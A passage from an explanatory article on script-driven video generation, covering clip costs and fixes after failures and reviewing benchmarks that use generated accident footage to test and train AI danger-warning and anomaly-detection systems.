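Checking the stills cuts the cost by about 20 percent because it lowers the average number of clips from 2.4 to 1.8. With Seedance 2.0 at $3.60 per clip, the total cost would fall from $10.58 to $8.12. On these assumptions, checking Omni's stills would pay for itself even if only one in 20 were faulty.

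Reviewing clips costs almost as much as generating them in this example. Having five people inspect every clip, as Leotta and colleagues did, would make review the largest expense by far. Screening the clips first with a vision-language model costs much less. Reading 21 frames with Gemini 3.6 Flash costs about two cents, plus a little for the answers, if each frame uses 560 tokens, the number Google counts for a picture given to one of its image models.

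The calculation leaves out the time spent writing the script. An hour of writing at the same wage adds $20 to the cost of a single clip, far more than checking the still saves, but only $0.20 per clip when spread over 100 clips. A detailed script therefore makes most sense when the user needs many clips or a particular event. A single sentence may be enough for one attractive shot of a kitchen.

### What to change after a failure

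When a clip fails, the user can generate it again unchanged, replace the still or rewrite the script. The failed clips usually indicate which is best:

| What the clips show | What to do |
|---|---|
| A fault that is already in the still, such as a second burner | Edit the still, or make a new one if several things are wrong |
| Different beats failing in different clips | Generate again without changes |
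| The same beat failing repeatedly from a sound still | Rewrite that beat, and split the scene if it keeps failing |
| The right events in the right order, but slightly early or late | Edit the clip, if nothing else is moving during the pause |

Three failures in a row are often enough to tell bad luck from a bad instruction. A beat that succeeds 80 percent of the time fails three times in a row in less than 1 percent of cases (0.2³). If the towel stays on the shelf in three clips, the user should recheck the still and then change the wording instead of paying for a fourth.

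Leotta and colleagues also chose each fix to suit the problem. If the action or camera movement was wrong, they reworded the prompt. For malformed faces or hands, they added terms such as "deformed iris" to the negative prompt. For flicker or weak adherence, they changed the sampling, for example by raising the guidance scale by 0.5 to 1 or using more denoising steps. Negative prompts had no effect on three of the models (MAGI-1, Helios and daVinci-MagiHuman), because the versions the team used have guidance built into their weights.

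Changing the script can also make the still out of date. Moving the towel to a hook, for example, requires a new still before generating another clip, but changing only how the towel falls does not. VISTA tracks these dependencies automatically. Without such software, a user can get the same protection by noting which version of the script each still and clip came from.

The least reliable beat is worth improving first. If the towel falls correctly in only 30 percent of clips, while the other three beats still succeed in 80 percent each, the scene takes 6.5 attempts on average, or $5.47 with Omni 1.2. Rewriting the towel's beat to succeed in 60 percent of clips would halve that cost, whereas improving one of the other beats from 80 to 90 percent would reduce it by only 11 percent.

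## Using the footage to test or train other AI systems

A system that monitors a kitchen for danger should give a warning before a towel catches fire. Testing it requires footage of many kinds of accidents, but cameras seldom record them and staging them could hurt someone, so researchers have begun to generate this footage from scripts.

### Why researchers generate accidents

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) argues against waiting for robots and other physical AI systems to cause real accidents, because waiting would produce little data and enormous harm to people. *GTA-Crime* (Kim, Ryu et al., 2025) cites rarity and ethics as reasons to use synthetic footage of shootings and stabbings, made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

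Researchers who generate footage can also choose its mix of events. Li and colleagues, who made the Pistachio videos by chaining clips, point out that video collections from the internet contain many violent incidents and street scenes but few landslides or equipment failures.

### Labels have to come from the footage

Every test clip needs a label that records the right answer. A label copied from the script's events and timings can be wrong, because video models often leave out an action or show it at the wrong time. For example, the script may call for a towel to fall from a shelf and catch fire, but in the video the towel stays on the shelf. A system that correctly reports no fire would then be marked wrong. Training on the same label would teach the system to report fires that aren't there.

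People, or a model whose answers people check, should therefore label the finished clip, preferably without seeing the script. Li and colleagues did this only in part. People labelled the abnormal events in their detection videos, but the written descriptions in a companion dataset began as the storylines used to generate the footage. A vision-language model then corrected the descriptions by comparing them with the videos.

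### From hospital reports to clips

Jindal and colleagues released a set of tests called ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. They built it from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reports into scenarios and prompts, and Veo 3 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe.

Five people watched each clip. They judged whether it showed a realistic risk of injury, as well as the injury's type and severity, and marked the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented it. Jindal and colleagues required 60 percent of the raters to agree, and dropped clips whose marked times had a standard deviation of 1 second or more. They also removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke physical laws.

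Of the 287 remaining clips, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 do not, though some of those 193 could confuse a viewer. It is unclear how many of the 193 were meant to be harmless, but a label copied from an injury report would have been wrong for all of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The raters' times could vary by almost that much, so the test can't measure differences between good systems that are much smaller than this.

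The models did worse on video than on written scenarios. The gap in recognising risks was 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. Weak video understanding is one explanation, but a generated clip may also show a hazard less clearly than a sentence describes it.

### Marking when danger begins

HomeSafe-Bench, from March 2026, has 438 videos of household robots. Pu and colleagues generated some with Veo 3.1 and took others from BEHAVIOR, a physics simulation. They also steered robots into accidents by hand in the simulation. The simulated videos follow explicit physical rules, while the generated ones look more realistic.

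Two people independently marked five moments in each video. The table applies the definitions to the kitchen scene and shows the average gap between the two annotators' times in 235 videos that both considered valid.

| Moment | Definition | In the kitchen scene | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The action first heads towards danger | The towel starts to slip | 1.09 s |
| Point of no return | Harm becomes highly probable | The towel slides over the edge | 0.80 s |
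| Deadline | 0.2 s before the point of no return | Just before that | 0.62 s |
| Impact | The harm occurs | The corner touches the flame | 1.94 s |
| End | The situation is stable again | Not reached within 12 s | 1.33 s |

Even in the kitchen scene, annotators could disagree about the onset. One might place it at the first slip, and another several seconds earlier, when the burner lights under an overhanging towel.

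Annotators disagreed most about the time of impact, although contact sounds easy to see. This may be because they marked the final frame when there was no accident, so two annotators could be seconds apart if only one of them saw an accident. The deadline and the point of no return are supposed to be a fixed 0.2 seconds apart, so annotators should have disagreed equally about both. The figures differ, which suggests that annotators didn't always apply the rule.

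Pu and colleagues had 238 videos, or 54 percent, annotated again because the two annotators disagreed about a category or gave times that were too far apart.

A warning between the onset and the deadline earns 100 points, later warnings earn less, and warnings before the onset count as premature. InternVL3.5-8B scored highest, averaging 28.4. It reported danger in 97 percent of the videos, but too early in 54 percent. Every video contains a hazard, so a system that always raised an alarm would detect all of them. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a system raises an alarm in safe videos.

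### Scripting a visible build-up

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 481 videos with a risk and 259 safe ones. The driving and home videos are real. The team generated the healthcare and industrial videos with Kling v3 Omni because they found no existing dataset with enough suitable footage.

Footage can test a warning system only if it shows a sign of danger before the accident. The healthcare prompts divided 12 seconds of video into three 4-second shots: an ordinary scene, a sustained warning sign, and the accident with its aftermath. The industrial prompts, based on Chinese workplace-safety animations, also specified visible danger before the accident.

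People then marked the first frame that justified a warning and the first frame of the accident. In the healthcare clips, the time between the two ranged from 2.6 to 12 seconds. The schedule allows only 4 to 8 seconds, so labels copied from it would have been wrong for some clips.

The team kept 33 of 70 healthcare clips and 46 of 111 industrial ones. It then tested 13 models, which received the video a few seconds at a time. Under the strictest score, a model's first warning had to name the right hazard and come after the first visible sign but at least a second before the accident.

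| Domain | Footage | Videos with a risk | Median time from first sign to accident | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Real | 201 | 2.2 s | 5.1% |
| Daily life | Real | 201 | 5.3 s | 12.9% |
| Healthcare | Generated | 33 | 7.1 s | 14.5% |
| Industrial | Generated | 46 | 3.3 s | 24.9% |

The models scored higher on the generated videos, perhaps because the prompts required clear warning signs. But the subjects also differ, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to generation and how much to the setting.

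Because all 259 safe videos are real, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on generated footage of a hospital or factory. The imbalance would matter more in training, because a system could learn to treat the look of generated footage as a sign of danger.

### Checking each component

The largest of these datasets is AnomalyCraft-700K, from September 2026, by Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyCraft-700K*. It has 40,100 clips of 4 to 8 seconds, all made with Wan 2.2, and covers 29 kinds of abnormal event as well as normal scenes. The script for an event has five components, shown here for the towel:

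| Component | In the kitchen scene |
|---|---|
| Context | A home kitchen in the morning |
| Background | White tiles, a wooden shelf and a gas hob |
| Subject | The tea towel |
| Object | The lit burner |
| Directed interaction | The towel falls onto the burner |

The event has four stages, in this order: the towel hangs above the flame (initial stage), it slips (trigger), its corner lands in the flame (escalation), and smoke appears (outcome). The prompts describe the scene and the participants before the action. They end with what the subject and object do next, which helps keep the event from drifting near the end of the clip.

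After generation, a model checks every component separately and describes what the clip shows. If the script calls for a towel but a paper bag catches fire instead, the label changes to "paper bag". A clip can also move to another category, or be discarded if it fits none. People decide the unclear cases.

Long and colleagues built the dataset in three rounds, with less fixed in advance each time:

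| Round | What the researchers fixed | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Every component | 81.56% |
| II | The event itself, with a language model adding secondary details | 90.05% |
| III | Only the category, the subject and object, and their interaction | 95.55% |

Long and colleagues see the rise as evidence that their process produced the scripted components more reliably. The rate could also have risen because a script that fixes fewer details gives the video model less to get wrong, or because the first round had already shown which events Wan could generate. The retention rate also includes clips that passed only after someone corrected their labels, so it doesn't measure how closely the videos followed their scripts.

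As a useful safeguard, the dataset includes "hard normal" clips, which look like an accident or crime but show something harmless. For example, a person puts goods into a bag as a shoplifter would, but shop staff are supervising. A kitchen clip could show a cook deliberately lighting brandy in a pan, and a system that reacts to any flame would fail on it.

### Do scores on generated clips predict scores on real ones?

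None of these four datasets pairs its generated clips with real footage of the same events. The closest evidence comes from robotics, where researchers test a policy (the program that controls a robot) in a video model that generates what the robot would see after each action.

*RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight policies this way and found a correlation of 0.989 with their places on a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in 90 sessions.

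Such correlations don't mean that individual videos are reliable. In *WorldLine* (2026), a model judged from generated videos whether robots had succeeded at their tasks, and was right 74 percent of the time. If it is equally accurate for successes and failures, a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed in 64 percent of videos (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26), and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time would appear to succeed in 36 percent. The policies would still be ranked correctly, and the correlation across many policies could be perfect, even though about a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

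The absolute scores may also be inaccurate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher success rates in generated video than in reality. *PolaRiS* (2025) casts more doubt on open video models in varied scenes, because the one it tested often hallucinated while the robot was handling objects. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement between generated and real results depends on which policies researchers test. A new policy might exploit an error in the generated video and score higher than it should.

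The robot simulators also receive the robot's exact actions, while a scripted accident clip is generated without them. For warning systems, PaSBench-Video allows a rough check of whether generated videos rank models as real ones do. The rank correlation between its 13 models' strict scores on generated and real videos is about 0.74, calculated from the published results. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked second on generated videos and seventh on real ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh on generated videos and second on real ones.

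The settings could explain those differences, since the rank correlation between the two real domains, driving and daily life, is only about 0.26. A good score on generated factory accidents is therefore some evidence of general ability, but weak evidence about any particular use.

### Does training on generated clips help with real footage?

Generated clips can replace real footage of accidents in some training sets. In *PA-VAD*, Hashimoto, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of abnormal events on real footage of normal scenes and generated footage of abnormal ones. To generate the abnormal footage, they chose real surveillance images that suited each event, had a vision-language model write a prompt for each image, and animated the images. They then tested the detector on real videos.

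The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random abnormal frame as more suspicious than a random normal one. With 140 generated abnormal clips, the detector scored 98.2 percent on ShanghaiTech, a collection of campus surveillance videos, which was 0.6 points above the best detector trained on real abnormal footage. On XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, it led by 0.9 points.

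It did less well on UCF-Crime, which has more varied surveillance footage, scoring 82.5 percent. *GV-VAD* (2025) reports 88.7 percent on the same dataset for a detector trained on the real videos. Generated clips add little where plenty of real footage exists, and they can lower the score. Adding 600 clips from CogVideoX to the real training set raised the score to 88.9 percent, and to 89.3 percent after filtering the clips and giving them half the normal weight. With double weight, the score fell to 88.6 percent.

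Generated clips are more useful for training when they match their descriptions. In *Are Synthetic Videos Useful?*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,400 generated clips, then used the clips to train a system that finds videos from a text query and tested it on real videos. When the objects and scenes in the training clips matched the text well rather than badly, the share of searches that returned the right video first was 0.8 percentage points higher. For actions, the gain was 0.6 points. The effect is small, but it supports checking that clips match their text before training on them.

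Long and colleagues found that training on AnomalyCraft-700K raised one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hard normal clips from 75 to 99 percent. The test clips came from the same generator and process as the training clips, so the results don't yet show a benefit on real footage. The team leaves tests on other datasets to future work.

### Artifacts and easy scenes

A detector can pick up traces of generation that people miss. Hashimoto and colleagues found that their generated accidents tended to have exaggerated movement. A standard video network computed feature values that were about 12 percent larger overall for the generated accidents than for real ones. A detector trained on the generated accidents learned to identify accidents by these large values, which made it less sensitive to real ones.

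To correct this, they also generated normal scenes. They trained a second network to distinguish real normal scenes from generated ones, while training the detector to learn features that made this difficult, so that it would be less likely to treat signs of generation as signs of danger.

Having people check that clips look real isn't enough to rule out this problem. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips, without sound. The viewers identified 60 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. They recognised 79 percent of image-to-video clips as generated but only 43 percent of text-to-video clips. The image-to-video clips came from LTX Video and the text-to-video clips from Veo 3, so this difference doesn't show that a first frame makes footage look less real.

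Selection creates another bias. Zhao, Xie and colleagues narrowed 1,460 possibly dangerous medical conversations down to 71 scenarios, favouring events that a single camera could show and a video model could generate reliably, such as falls, choking and seizures. This excluded less visible emergencies, such as a wrong dose of medicine. The timing rule in ASIMOV-2.0 similarly removes cases where people disagree about the last chance to act, and real accidents include many such cases.

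Even a fair check can distort the mix of events in a dataset. Suppose someone generates 100 clips of the falling towel and 100 of a dropped pan, and 30 towel clips and 80 pan clips pass. Pans then make up 73 percent of the dataset, only because the model generates them more reliably. Generating towel clips until 80 pass would restore the balance. The dataset should still report how many attempts each event took, because the towel clips that pass may be the simplest ones.

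### The only ethical option, or a test of the generator?

The ethical case for generating accident footage is strong when the alternative is to endanger people, but weaker when real footage already exists. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found 402 usable videos of real risks on the road and in daily life, from dashcams, home cameras and other collections. But household robots are still too rare for much footage of their accidents to exist, and privacy limits what cameras can record in hospitals.

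Critics can reply that an ethical test still has to measure the right thing. A system might do well on fires generated by Wan because it has learned how smoke looks in Wan's videos, and then miss a real fire. It isn't yet clear how common this is. Detectors trained on generated accidents can work on real ones, but Hashimoto and colleagues had to correct for artifacts to achieve this.

Generated clips can help developers find weaknesses in a system and compare early versions of it. For example, missing an obvious generated fire is a reason to investigate. But a system that detects every generated fire may still fail in a real kitchen, so it makes sense to require tests on real footage before relying on it.

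Some of the real footage needed is safe to film. For example, a user can record towels sliding onto a cold hob and generate matching clips with the burner unlit. A warning system should raise no alarms for either set. If it raises more for the generated clips, it is reacting to how the footage was made, and its scores on the generated fires are probably too high.
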